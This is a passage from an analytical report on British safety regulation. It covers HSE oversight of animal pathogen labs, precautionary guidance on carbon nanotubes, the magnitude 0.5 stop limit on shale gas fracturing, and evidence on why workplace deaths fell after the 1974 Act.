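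Sir Bill Callaghan reviewed the system for the government, which accepted all his recommendations. Since April 2008 HSE has inspected animal pathogen laboratories and enforced the rules, while Defra has continued to issue the licences. The UK government also decided that work with live viruses could not extend to the rest of the Pirbright site until HSE had inspected the containment facilities and operating procedures there. Callaghan also wanted a single legal framework for genetically modified organisms, human pathogens and animal pathogens, but in 2014 HSE still described this as a longer-term goal.

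HSE later prosecuted the renamed Pirbright Institute for eight breaches of its licence, in the first case under a 2008 order on animal pathogens. 6 Pump Court's *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures*, a note from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, lists failures to assess risks properly, maintain negative air pressure and keep regulators informed. No virus had escaped, and the institute had reported the breaches itself. The specific licence conditions gave HSE something definite to enforce before any harm occurred, but the penalties were small. The maximum was £5,000 a breach, and the institute was fined £22,000.

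## Carbon nanotubes and other manufactured nanomaterials

Nanomaterials consist largely of particles measuring 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in at least one dimension. Britain wrote special regulations for genetic modification within five years of the first scientific warning, but for nanomaterials HSE applied the existing law on hazardous substances and published guidance on how to comply. Nanomaterials are therefore a good test of whether flexible duties can deal with a new hazard without a law written for it.

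### Why size and shape matter

Smaller particles have more surface area for their weight, and so more places to react with living tissue. They can also behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Solid silver does not dissolve in water, for example, but nanoscale silver releases silver ions into it. This example comes from the UK NanoSafety Group's *Working Safely with Nanomaterials in Research & Development* (2016), written by safety specialists from universities, HSE and research bodies. The guide also says that toxicity does not rise suddenly when a particle shrinks below 100 nanometres, and that many nanoparticles probably pose little hazard to the lungs at plausible exposures.

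A nanomaterial's shape can matter as much as its size. Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon, some of them sixty times stronger than steel and six times lighter. A long, thin fibre drifts through the airways like a much smaller particle and can settle deep in the lung. Cells called macrophages normally engulf and clear whatever lands there, but they cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and their failed attempts cause inflammation.

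Asbestos fibres do harm by lodging in the membrane around the lungs, where mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually begins. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a review, suggests that long nanotubes would lodge there too. Many nanotubes, however, curl into dense tangles and do not act as fibres.

### The gap identified in 2004

In June 2003 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned a report on nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (Kalaugher, 2004) quotes Ann Dowling, who chaired the working group, as saying there was "a gap in the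 current regulation of nanoparticles". A company that made a familiar chemical in nanoscale form did not have to do additional testing. Dowling wanted the law to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals for testing and labelling.

General duties should fill a gap like this, and they partly did. Employers already had to protect people who worked with nanoparticles, and manufacturers had the research duty in section 6 of the 1974 Act. But five years later HSE still considered it good practice for suppliers to label nanotubes "Caution: substance not yet fully tested", so the research duty had not produced the missing data.

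Nobody knew much about exposure either. An early HSE-funded review estimated that up to 2,000 people in universities and new nanoparticle companies might be exposed. It found little evidence that anyone had adequately assessed the exposure of workers who made nanoparticles.

### The Edinburgh experiment

In May 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published the experiment that prompted alarm about carbon nanotubes. *Mesothelioma* (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, 2009) describes the method. The team injected 50 micrograms of nanotubes into the abdominal cavity of each mouse, because this cavity has the same kind of lining as the space around the lungs. Other mice received carbon black (a sooty powder) or amosite, a form of asbestos. After 24 hours and after seven days, the researchers measured inflammation in fluid from the cavity and examined the diaphragm for granulomas,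 small clusters of cells that form around foreign bodies the body cannot clear.

| Material injected | Length | Marked inflammation and granulomas |
|---|---|---|
| Long nanotubes, first sample | 24% over 15 micrometres | Yes |
| Long nanotubes, second sample | 84% over 15 micrometres | Yes |
| Short nanotubes | 1–5 micrometres | No |
| Tangled nanotubes | 5–20 micrometres | No |
| Carbon black | Not fibres | No |
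| Long amosite asbestos | 50% over 15 micrometres | Yes |
| Short amosite asbestos | 4.5% over 15 micrometres | No |

The result was persuasive because short nanotubes and carbon black had little or no effect, which means carbon itself was probably not the cause. Length also made the same difference to nanotubes as it did to asbestos.

The experiment could not show that nanotubes endanger workers. Injection bypassed the lungs, so the experiment did not test whether people would inhale enough long nanotubes or whether the nanotubes would reach the lining. Seven days was also too short for cancer to develop, and a single dose could not show how the effect varied with exposure.

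Later studies addressed some of these limits. *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* reports an experiment on mice with a mutation that makes them prone to cancer. Injections led to fatal mesothelioma in 4 of 20 mice given 3 micrograms and 17 of 20 given 30 micrograms. Injected nanotubes also caused mesothelioma in rats, but *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* warns that such results cannot be used to estimate risk without evidence from inhalation. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify any of the others.

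### HSE's precautionary guidance

HSE published an information sheet on carbon nanotubes on 6 March 2009 (Bergeson, 2009, *HSE Publishes Information Sheet Regarding the Risk Management of CNTs*). This was less than ten months after the Edinburgh results, whereas Britain took ten years after Flixborough to require safety reports from chemical plants. The difference is expected under the argument from lag, because HSE only had to explain how an existing duty applied.

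The duty came from the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH), which require employers to assess the risks from hazardous substances and to prevent exposure or, where that is not reasonably practicable, control it adequately. The regulations are narrower than the general duties in the 1974 Act but leave most of the choice of precautions to the employer.

Nobody had shown that nanotubes were hazardous to people, so employers might have been unsure whether COSHH applied. In the sheet, reproduced in Nanowerk's *UK body cautions about carbon nanotubes* (2009), HSE told employers to assess all work with nanotubes despite the missing information, and warned that it might take enforcement action against those who failed to do so properly. This eased a problem with hidden hazards, where prosecutors may be unable to prove a risk, because an inspector can object to a missing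 or careless assessment without first proving that the substance causes disease.

Although the Edinburgh finding concerned long, straight nanotubes, HSE wanted a high level of control for every type unless there was sound, documented evidence about the hazards of inhaling it. An employer who wanted to relax the controls therefore had to find that evidence.

With *Using nanomaterials at work* (March 2013), HSE extended its guidance to all manufactured nanomaterials, while identifying where nanotubes and similar long-lasting fibres needed different treatment. In a guide developed with HSE, the NanoSafety Group advises laboratories to assume that a nanomaterial is hazardous "until proven otherwise" if its toxicity is unknown or unclear. The group acknowledges that its advice may go further than the law requires.

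Guidance of this kind is also easy to relax. In 2009 HSE considered it unsuitable to handle nanotubes in cabinets that filter air and return it to the room. By 2016 the NanoSafety Group accepted some of these cabinets for small quantities, if laboratories maintained them rigorously and could not reasonably vent the air outside.

### What a laboratory had to do

A researcher who wants to weigh half a gram of nanotube powder must first assess the risk in writing. The assessment must consider whether a safer material would work or whether the nanotubes could stay in liquid, where they are less likely to become airborne. The NanoSafety Group recommends that a senior colleague check the assessment.

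If the work has to involve dry powder, the researcher should weigh it inside a ducted fume cupboard or similar enclosure with a high-efficiency filter. Manufacturers did not design fume cupboards for nanomaterials, so the laboratory should look for evidence that its own cupboard keeps them from escaping. The researcher wears two pairs of disposable gloves and a coat made of material that does not hold dust, which rules out wool and cotton. A mask is for emergencies and extra protection, and does not replace the enclosure.

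A damp paper towel on the work surface catches stray powder. Afterwards the researcher wipes everything down with wet cloths, since brushing would put the powder back into the air, and seals the waste in two bags. The Environment Agency preferred to dispose of the waste in a high-temperature incinerator for hazardous waste. COSHH also contains some fixed rules. For example, employers must have the ventilation thoroughly examined at least every 14 months.

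Most of these precautions were already good practice for dangerous dusts, and they determined what the duty required. HSE only had to decide how strictly to apply them to a dust whose danger was uncertain.

### Benchmarks for exposure

HSE's guidance on nanotubes came without a legal limit on how much a worker could breathe. In 2007 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes voluntary technical standards, had suggested a benchmark of 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre of air for nanoscale fibres longer than 5 micrometres, a tenth of the limit for asbestos. BSI called it a "pragmatic guidance level only", according to *Nanotechnology* (2008) by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the American government's research agency for workplace safety.

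In *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013), NIOSH later recommended its own limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre, averaged over an eight-hour day. Of the 54 animal studies it reviewed, 44 found inflammation in the lungs and 25 found scarring. NIOSH chose 1 microgram because that was the lowest concentration its method could reliably measure. In a 2010 draft, when the method was less sensitive, the lowest measurable level had been 7 micrograms. NIOSH did not regard the limit as safe and urged employers to keep exposure lower. It estimated that between 0.5% and 16% of workers exposed at the limit throughout their careers could develop early signs of lung damage.

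The two benchmarks are hard to compare because the British one is a fibre count and the American one is a mass of carbon. The 2012 study of cancer-prone mice allows a rough conversion for MWCNT-7, since 300 micrograms of it contained about 100 million fibres. At that ratio, the American benchmark of 1 microgram per cubic metre is about 0.33 fibres per cubic centimetre. Jaurand and colleagues report that 27% of the fibres in an earlier sample were longer than 5 micrometres, which would make about 0.09 long fibres per cubic centimetre, or nine times the BSI benchmark. The British benchmark is therefore stricter for this type, but only the American one would restrict a batch of very short nanotubes.

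Neither figure is binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets legal limits in the United States, had none for nanotubes when NIOSH published its recommendation. In 2016 the NanoSafety Group wrote that Britain had no legal limit for any nanomaterial and that the NIOSH figure had no legal basis there.

The main argument for a legal limit is that, without one, companies may use a limit meant for a different material. NIOSH noted in 2008 that some manufacturers' safety data sheets suggested a limit for nanotubes of 5,000 micrograms per cubic metre, the American limit for graphite. It estimated that a month of exposure at that concentration could give a worker a dose equivalent to the one that had scarred the lungs of mice.

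HSE also had good reasons to wait before setting a limit. Portable instruments cannot easily distinguish nanotubes from other tiny particles in ordinary air, and experts disagreed about whether to measure the nanotubes' weight, number or surface area. An official limit can also make employers complacent, as the 90-decibel noise limit did in the Baker case. A limit of 1 microgram might have had the same effect, even though some risk would have remained. But HSE could have ruled out the graphite figure in law without knowing exactly what the right limit was.

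The approach has changed little since. In July 2026 HSE still directed employers to its 2013 guidance under COSHH, and in August 2026 NIOSH still listed its recommendation of 1 microgram.

### Compliance and disease

The guidance reached some of its intended users. The University of Edinburgh included HSE's advice on fume cupboards and filters in its safety rules, and the University of Oxford requires risk assessments for nanomaterials and identifies nanotubes as a particular concern. However, these written rules are not evidence of what people inhale in practice.

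HSE's *Summary of work undertaken to assess workplace exposure and control measures* describes visits to companies that made or used nanomaterials. Only four companies volunteered. According to JD Supra, the researchers found that existing good practice could reduce exposure, but the companies' COSHH assessments were not specific to nanomaterials and every one they reviewed could have been better. The Synergist's *Report Seeks to Improve Understanding of U.K. Nanomaterials Industry* (2015) notes that some companies saw no specific risk in the materials they handled and had not trained staff to work with them.

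Four companies are too few to represent an industry, but companies that volunteer for such a visit are unlikely to be the worst. The findings also weaken the argument that companies understand their own risks best. University researchers, not manufacturers, produced the evidence that changed HSE's advice, and some of the companies closest to the risk did not recognise it. Guidance without an exposure limit was probably enough for a university with safety specialists and good fume cupboards, but there is little evidence that it was enough for small companies.

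Health records cannot yet show whether carbon nanotubes cause disease in workers. In 2013 NIOSH knew of no reports of illness in workers who made or used nanotubes, and in late 2025 *Nanomaterials*, from Northern Ireland's safety regulator HSENI, still reported no link with occupational disease. But mesothelioma usually appears 30 years or more after exposure to asbestos. If nanotubes act at a similar pace, any resulting illness in people who first handled them in the early 2000s would mostly appear in the 2030s or later.

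Lung scarring might appear sooner, since it developed within weeks in mice. NIOSH recommended medical screening for exposed workers in 2013 because doctors can detect scarring. The NanoSafety Group considered specific health checks impractical in 2016, and HSENI does not require them, saying that no suitable test exists. If few people are looking for cases, the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

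Asbestos shows the harm such a delay can do. British officials documented lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930, and regulations in 1931 prescribed dust controls for the factories. Researchers linked asbestos to mesothelioma in 1960. Neither the prescriptive 1931 rules nor the goal-setting 1974 Act ended the danger promptly, and Britain did not ban blue and brown asbestos until the mid-1980s, or white asbestos until 1999.

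HSE acted much earlier on nanotubes, before anyone had linked them to a human illness. It recommends that employers record who works with nanomaterials, which ones, and for how long. These records could help researchers trace the cause of any disease that appears. But HSE proposed them as best practice, so companies that saw no risk may not have kept them.

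## Earthquakes from shale gas fracturing and the traffic-light limits

After 2012, British regulators required shale gas operators to stop injecting fluid if a tremor reached magnitude 0.5, which is normally too weak for anyone to feel. This numerical limit supplemented goal-setting law on well safety. By contrast, HSE asked for strict controls on carbon nanotubes but set no legal limit on exposure.

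### How injected fluid causes earthquakes

Shale holds gas but lets very little of it flow into a well. To release the gas, an operator pumps water, sand and chemicals into the well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. A long well needs several rounds of this, called stages. The oil and gas industries have used the method for decades, according to *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012), a review by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering for the government's chief scientific adviser.

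Fracturing the rock causes tremors that only instruments detect. A larger tremor can occur if the fluid reaches a fault that is already under stress. The surrounding rock presses the two sides of a fault together, and friction stops them from sliding. Fluid inside the fault pushes the sides apart, which reduces the friction, and the fault may slip. The Royal Geographical Society's *Seismic shift* points out that nobody knows in advance where every fault lies, so the likelihood of a tremor is hard to predict.

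British seismologists report the size of these tremors as local magnitude (ML), which they calculate from the largest movement on a seismograph, adjusted for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole unit means ten times as much ground movement at the same distance and roughly thirty times as much energy. Very small tremors have negative magnitudes. Britain has a magnitude 4 earthquake, which many people feel, every three or four years.

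### Preese Hall

In spring 2011 Cuadrilla Resources fractured a shale gas well at Preese Hall, near Blackpool. On 1 April a magnitude 2.3 earthquake followed the second stage of fracturing, and on 27 May a magnitude 1.5 earthquake followed the fourth. Cuadrilla suspended the work and paid consultants to study the cause. The energy department then asked three specialists to check the results.

Green, Styles and Baptie (2012), in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, agreed with the consultants that the injections had caused the earthquakes, but disputed their view that earthquakes at other wells were very unlikely. They said that there was too little data to support this, that nobody had identified the fault that slipped, and that other faults in the area might be close to slipping. The next two wells that Cuadrilla fractured both caused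 earthquakes.

Cuadrilla had better access to the site than anyone and had paid for detailed modelling, but the outside reviewers judged the risk better, which counts against the argument from knowledge.

"Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing", a 2012 review, found no reason to stop Cuadrilla from continuing cautiously. It recommended injecting a small volume before each main stage, letting it flow back at once and checking the results. The third stage at Preese Hall had used less fluid and a rapid flowback, and had caused no detectable tremors. The review also recommended instruments that could locate tremors as small as magnitude −1 almost immediately, and a halt to injection at magnitude 0.5. In December 2012 the government let fracturing resume under rules based on this advice.

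### Well law, fracture plans and the number

HSE enforced the goal-setting law on the well itself. As with offshore wells, the operator had to design and build the well so that, so far as was reasonably practicable, nothing escaped unintentionally. An independent examiner reviewed the design. The academies praised this approach for encouraging innovation and continuous improvement, but wanted clearer guidelines on the examiner's independence, and site visits to check that operators followed the agreed design. Earthquakes can also affect the well. After the magnitude 2.3 event, a survey at Preese Hall showed that the well had deformed by more than half an inch along a section of about 50 metres, although the consultants concluded that it remained sound.

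The operator also had to write a hydraulic fracture plan. CSEG Recorder's *Unintentional seismicity induced by hydraulic fracturing* lists the main requirements, including assessing nearby faults, planning how to deal with the seismic risk, and monitoring before, during and after the work. The plan resembled an offshore safety case, but the regulator that examined it was the Oil and Gas Authority (OGA), which had taken over licensing from the energy department.

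The OGA also enforced the numerical limit, known as the traffic-light system. Below magnitude 0 the light was green and injection continued as planned. Between 0 and 0.5 it was amber, and the operator had to proceed with caution. At 0.5 or above it was red, and the operator had to stop injecting and reduce the pressure in the well.

The general duties that HSE enforces would have been a weak basis on their own for controlling the tremors. They protect people's health and safety, and a tremor can alarm residents and crack plaster without endangering anyone. In June 2012 the academies were still asking the energy department to consider how to regulate induced earthquakes. The general duties had a similar gap for genetically modified crops.

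### Why the limit was so low

A tremor limit needs a wider safety margin than a speed limit. A car slows as soon as the driver brakes, but a fault may go on slipping after the pumps stop, because the fluid is still under pressure and can still spread through the rock. The two largest tremors at Preese Hall each came about ten hours after an injection, while the well was shut in under high pressure. The largest tremor before the magnitude 2.3 earthquake was one of magnitude 1.4 the previous day. That increase of 0.9 means about eight times as much ground movement.

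A stop limit has to allow for this rise:

highest acceptable stop limit = smallest harmful magnitude − largest rise expected after stopping

Cuadrilla's consultants used a German standard on vibration in buildings to estimate that the smallest earthquake that could cause damage was magnitude 2.6. They subtracted 0.9 from this and proposed a limit of 1.7.

Green and colleagues considered a limit of 1.7 undesirably high because it would have required no action before the magnitude 2.3 earthquake. A limit of 0.5 would have required a response to the magnitude 1.4 tremor, when Cuadrilla could still have released the pressure in the well. The lower limit also left more room for error, which was sensible because the figure of 0.9 came from a single well. The reviewers also wanted to make tremors that residents could feel less likely, whether or not they did any damage.

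The table compares the ground movement from different tremors at the same distance, taking a tremor at the stop limit as 1.

| Magnitude | Relative ground movement | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Stop limit |
| 1.4 | 8 | Largest tremor before the main Preese Hall earthquake |
| 1.7 | 16 | Limit proposed by Cuadrilla's consultants |
| 2.3 | 63 | Largest earthquake at Preese Hall, 2011 |
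| 2.6 | 126 | Consultants' estimate of the smallest damaging earthquake |
| 2.9 | 251 | Largest earthquake at Preston New Road, 2019 |
| 3.0 | 316 | Largest earthquake the reviewers expected |

### Preston New Road

In October 2018 Cuadrilla began fracturing at Preston New Road, near Blackpool. A tremor of magnitude 0.76 soon set off a red light. According to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Minor seismic events recorded in the Preston New Road area*, the fracture plan required Cuadrilla to stop injecting for 18 hours, reduce the pressure in the well and keep monitoring. British Geological Survey data cited by UKOOG, the industry's trade body, show 88 seismic events recorded in Britain in the 100 days around the work, 54 of them linked to the site. The largest tremor from this first well reached magnitude 1.5, with ten times the ground movement of a tremor at the red-light limit.

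Cuadrilla fractured a second well in August 2019. After a tremor on 21 August, it paused again and checked the well. The next day, UKOOG's *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday* (2019) reassured residents that people do not normally feel events below magnitude 2. On 26 August, more than two days after the last injection, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake shook the area. In a statement hosted by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, the geologist Stuart Haszeldine writes that residents felt tremors from Cuadrilla's sites across an area 28 kilometres wide.

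One purpose of the limit was to prevent earthquakes that people would notice. The red lights had led to pauses, but such an earthquake still happened. It was larger than the magnitude of 2.6 that the consultants had treated as the threshold for damage, though slightly smaller than the maximum the reviewers had expected.

This time the OGA went beyond the 18-hour pause and suspended fracturing while it considered whether the precautions and assumptions in Cuadrilla's plan were still appropriate, according to Oilfield Technology's *OGA announces suspension of fraccing at Preston New Road*. Fracturing at the site never resumed.

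### Too strict, or impossible to justify?

Operators complained that the magnitude 0.5 limit was far stricter than the limits on comparable activities. The Oil and Gas Authority itself described Britain's thresholds as the most precautionary in the world. Coal mining had caused British earthquakes of up to magnitude 4. When testing at a deep geothermal well in Cornwall caused a magnitude 1.7 tremor in 2022, the operator paused for 24 hours, whereas a shale gas operator would have had to stop at magnitude 0.5, which is a sixteenth of the ground movement.

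Part of this complaint is mistaken. Nobody thought a magnitude 0.5 tremor was dangerous. The limit for stopping work was set that low because a larger tremor might follow. The geothermal comparison is harder to dismiss, since geothermal projects also inject fluid into deep rock. But the OGA's review of other countries gives some support for caution. It found that the largest earthquakes it identified, those above magnitude 4, happened where there was no traffic-light system, where the operator had not followed it, or where the thresholds were too high to work. That is a good argument for a low limit, though not for 0.5 in particular. Green and colleagues had expected regulators to adjust the figure with experience, but the government never did.

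Seismologists identified prediction as a more basic problem. The OGA published its studies of the first Preston New Road well on 2 November 2019, having found that nobody could accurately predict the probability or magnitude of earthquakes from fracturing, according to Registered Gas Engineer's *No more fracking, says government*. In July that year, *Predicting seismic activity at fracking sites to prevent earthquakes* (2019) had announced a more effective forecasting method from the University of Bristol. But after four more studies, of the second well, the OGA still saw "significant uncertainties and challenges" in predicting and managing the earthquakes, according to the news site Drill or Drop's *Fracking earthquakes are unpredictable and could damage buildings* (2020).

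Poor prediction is a reason to have a stop limit, because an operator who could forecast earthquakes would avoid the injections that cause them. It also makes any particular limit hard to defend, because the calculation depends on how much larger a later tremor might be. Without a reliable estimate of that, nobody can show whether a limit of magnitude 0.5 was too strict or too lax.

### From moratorium to bill

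The government announced a moratorium on fracturing in England on the day the OGA published its studies. The business secretary, Andrea Leadsom, said "we cannot rule out future unacceptable impacts on the local community", according to the Energy Institute's *UK government ends support for fracking*. The pause would last until new evidence showed that fracturing could be done safely. Cuadrilla argued in December 2020 that the studies of the second well justified reconsidering the moratorium.

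In April 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, asked the British Geological Survey (BGS) whether the science had advanced. The BGS's *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* (2022) concluded that forecasting these earthquakes was still a scientific challenge and that some shale areas needed more data. The government published the review on 22 September and confirmed the same day that it would lift the moratorium, citing energy supply. Keating's *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England* quotes the government's view that it was right "to pursue all means" of increasing oil and gas production. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium the next month, after becoming prime minister.

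The moratorium is a policy of refusing consent, not a statutory ban. In June 2026 the energy minister, Lord Whitehead, told Parliament that it would continue to apply to existing licences (Whitehead, *Fracking*, 2026). The Energy Independence Bill, introduced on 4 November 2026, would end new onshore licences in England, including any that a company could use for shale gas. The Commons began its second-reading debate on 2 December, and the bill is not yet law. On 30 November the Northern Ireland Assembly passed a bill to end onshore petroleum licensing (4NI, *Assembly Backs Onshore Oil And Gas Bill*, 2026).

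The moratorium in England covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Hayhurst (2026), in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, reports that companies are seeking to fracture rock with smaller volumes at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told MPs there was no clear evidence that such work caused tremors people could feel, but the Labour MP Alison Hume said there was strong evidence that it carried the same risks. Claire Young, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the law to define fracturing by its purpose and effects rather than by "an arbitrary measure of fluid used".

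Young's objection applies much more to the volume threshold than to the traffic-light limit. Seismometers measure the effect an injection has had on the rock. The volume of fluid is only a rough guide to the effect it might have, as computing power is to the risks of an AI model. Injecting less fluid probably reduces the risk, as the third stage at Preese Hall suggests, but a small injection into a stressed fault could be riskier than a large one elsewhere.

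### What a stop limit adds to a general duty

Under a general duty alone, an operator has to decide during the work whether the risk is low enough to continue, when stopping is expensive and the evidence is unclear. A regulator who disagrees has to argue about what was reasonably practicable. A stop limit settles the question before work starts, so at Preston New Road the OGA needed only a seismometer reading to know that Cuadrilla had to stop.

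A traffic-light limit works only if something measurable happens before the harm. Small tremors were an imperfect warning. At Preese Hall there were unusually few of them relative to the larger ones, so the operator had less warning than it would normally expect. The limit also has to be far enough below the harmful level to allow for tremors after injection stops. When the limit was introduced, the evidence for that margin came from one well.

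Someone must have the power to stop the work and decide when it may restart. The Oil and Gas Authority (OGA) could order a pause under the fracture plan, and could suspend the whole operation when the plan's assumptions came into doubt. Restarting after a red light was routine if the operator had followed the plan. After the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, restarting required evidence that the next earthquake would be tolerable, and nobody could provide it.

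The general duty remained necessary because a well can leak without causing a tremor. The academies thought that faulty wells and surface spills were more likely than the fractures to contaminate the environment.

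## The fall in workplace deaths since 1974 and its causes

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974, the year Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act. In the year to March 2026 they killed 126 workers. Supporters often credit the Act for the difference. An article on the website IPESearch marking the Act's fortieth anniversary cited the accident figures as evidence of its "enormous impact", and the Löfstedt review of safety law drew on the same record in 2011. The actual fall in deaths is larger than the difference between these totals, but the law is only one of several possible causes.

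### Counting the deaths

The 1974 total of 651 deaths covers only employees, because the authorities did not receive reports of self-employed workers' deaths before 1981. Current totals include both groups. HSE's provisional total for 2024/25 was 124, and FM Business Daily's *Workplace death reduction no cause for celebration* (2025) reports that 49 of those workers were self-employed. The other 75 were employees, 88% fewer than in 1974, whereas comparing the two totals directly gives a fall of only 81%. HSE later raised the 2024/25 total to 128, and the 2025/26 total of 126 is still provisional.

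The number of people in work has grown by about 30% since the early 1970s, so the death rate is a better measure than the total number of deaths. The figures below come from *Forgotten fatalities* (Roberts, Carter and colleagues, 2021), except the last, which comes from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Deaths a year per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 26 |
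| 1920s | 16 |
| Late 1940s | 8.4 |
| 1970s | 3.0 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.5 |
| 2025/26 | 0.37 |

### A decline that began before the Act

The workplace death rate fell by about 88% between 1900 and the 1970s, under the laws that the Robens committee wanted to replace. Spence (2022), HSE's former chief statistician, calculated in *Reflections on Robens* that it fell by another 88% between 1974 and 2019/20. The second fall took 45 years, compared with about 75 for the first, but some of the acceleration came before the 1974 Act. Spence estimates that deaths fell by 3.5% a year in the 1960s and that the rate fell by 4.8% a year after 1974.

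If the rate had kept falling by 3.5% a year, it would have been 80% lower in 2019/20 than in 1974. By this estimate, about nine-tenths of the fall since 1974 would have happened anyway. The remaining tenth still matters, because on the old trend the death rate in 2019/20 would have been about two-thirds higher than it was.

Deaths among all the employees in the Robens committee's figures fell fairly steadily over the 1960s, by about a third, although the committee feared that the decline had already stalled. The figures are incomplete and cover only one decade, so they are a weak basis for predicting whether the decline would have continued.

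### Fewer people in dangerous jobs

Workplace deaths can fall without any workplace becoming safer, if people move from dangerous jobs to safe ones. In an invented example, a country has 8 million factory workers and 12 million office workers. Accidents kill 10 in every 100,000 factory workers each year, and 1 in every 100,000 office workers. If 5 million jobs move from factories to offices over the next few decades and these rates stay the same, annual deaths fall from 920 to 470.

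| | Deaths in factories | Deaths in offices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| After the jobs move, with the same risks | 300 | 170 | 470 |
| If the risks also fall, to 4 and 0.5 per 100,000 | 120 | 85 | 205 |

The move alone cuts deaths by 49%, although every factory and office is as dangerous as before. If the risks fall as well, deaths drop by 715, and the move seems to account for 450 of that drop, or 63%. But that share depends on the order of the calculation. Lower risks with no change in jobs would have cut deaths from 920 to 380, leaving only 175, or 24%, attributable to the move. Any claim that a certain percentage of a fall came from changes in employment involves a choice of this kind.

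In Britain, farming, mining, manufacturing and construction provided 39.2% of jobs in 1974 and 16.4% by 2016, according to Spence. If the average risk in those four industries had stayed the same, the shift to services could have cut the death rate by at most 58%, even if nobody died in service jobs. The rate fell by 88%, so the average risk in those industries must have fallen too.

The average could still have fallen because the most dangerous of those industries shrank. Roberts and colleagues report that coal mining accidents killed 638 people in the 1970s and 7 in the 2010s, while miners' risk rose from 8 to 48 times that of the general workforce. Multiplying these ratios by the general rates gives about 24 deaths a year per 100,000 miners in both decades. The 2010s figure rests on only seven deaths, but it suggests that coal mining deaths fell because the mines closed, not because mining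 became safer. In the 1970s coal mining accounted for about 64 deaths a year, roughly a tenth of the national total.

The best-known British estimate that adjusts for types of job covers injuries, not deaths. *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (Davies and Jones, 2005), a study for HSE, found that occupation affected a person's risk more than anything else. The rate of reported non-fatal injury fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Changes in occupation alone would have cut it by about 20%, so the risk in a given job fell by about a sixth over those 17 years. From these figures, Spence attributes about 60% of the fall to the changing mix of jobs, while HSE attributes around half.

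Davies and Jones also used a household survey to predict injury rates from 1993 to 2004, based on who was working, where and in what jobs. The predictions closely matched the actual rates, and no industry's rate fell by more than predicted. This suggests that the law did little to make individual jobs safer in those years. But the study's earliest figures date from twelve years after the Act, so it cannot rule out a large effect in the 1970s and early 1980s.

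### Machinery and medicine

Some of the improvement in older industries came from new equipment. Before 1914, between 400 and 600 of every 100,000 merchant seafarers died in accidents each year, largely because of the loss of sailing ships. Owners had retired most of those ships by the end of the First World War, and the rate then dropped sharply. In the South Wales coalfield, roof falls and explosions caused 55% of accidental deaths between 1900 and 1938, but 24% between 1970 and 1978. Better roof supports and gas control are the likely reasons.

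Technology and law are partly connected, though. The 1965 regulations on power presses and manufacturers' duties under section 6 of the 1974 Act were both meant to make equipment safer. If a factory replaces an old machine with a safer one, the accident statistics don't show whether the designer was obeying the law, copying a foreign competitor or trying to save labour.

Spence suggests that better emergency care may have made workplace injuries less severe. Emergency care doesn't prevent injuries, so if it were the main cause of the fall in deaths, deaths would have fallen much faster than injuries. They fell only slightly faster, by 4.8% a year since 1974 against 4.0% for non-fatal injuries since 1986/87. The two periods differ and the injury figures are less reliable, but the comparison suggests that most of the fall in deaths came from fewer accidents.

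### Falls in other countries

If the 1974 Act was the main cause, Britain's death rate should have fallen faster than those of countries without such a law. Spence compared Britain with the large industrial economies that had at least 25 years of reasonably consistent figures.

| Country | Period | Average yearly change in death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990–2015 | −7.2% |
| Great Britain | 1974–2019/20 | −4.8% |
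| Poland | 1975–2015 | −4.7% |
| Canada | 1985–2018 | −4.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2019 | −4.5% |
| France | 1974–2015 | −4.4% |
| Japan | 1979–2020 | −4.2% |
| United States | 1992–2018 | −1.1% |

Apart from Germany and the United States, these countries improved at almost the same pace, even though Poland was under communist rule until 1989. The shift to services does not explain why Britain did not pull ahead, because that shift was about as fast in Britain as in Japan, slower than in Germany and faster than in North America.

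Spence assumed that none of these countries had a system like the one Robens introduced, but he did not examine their laws. The assumption is doubtful for the later years, because the 1989 European directive on workers' safety applied to France, Germany and Spain too and gave them a broad duty. If general duties do reduce deaths, they would have lowered the other countries' figures as well, and the comparison would understate their effect.

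HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) measured Britain against 35 countries, adjusting for the mix of industries and adding work-related road deaths to the British figures to match foreign practice. Most of the countries had higher death rates than Britain, and only the Netherlands had a lower one, but trends in the rates rarely differed significantly from Britain's. The figures start in 2012 at the earliest, so they cannot show when Britain gained its advantage. It may predate the Robens report, whose tables for manufacturing already showed Britain comparing well.

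### The evidence from injuries

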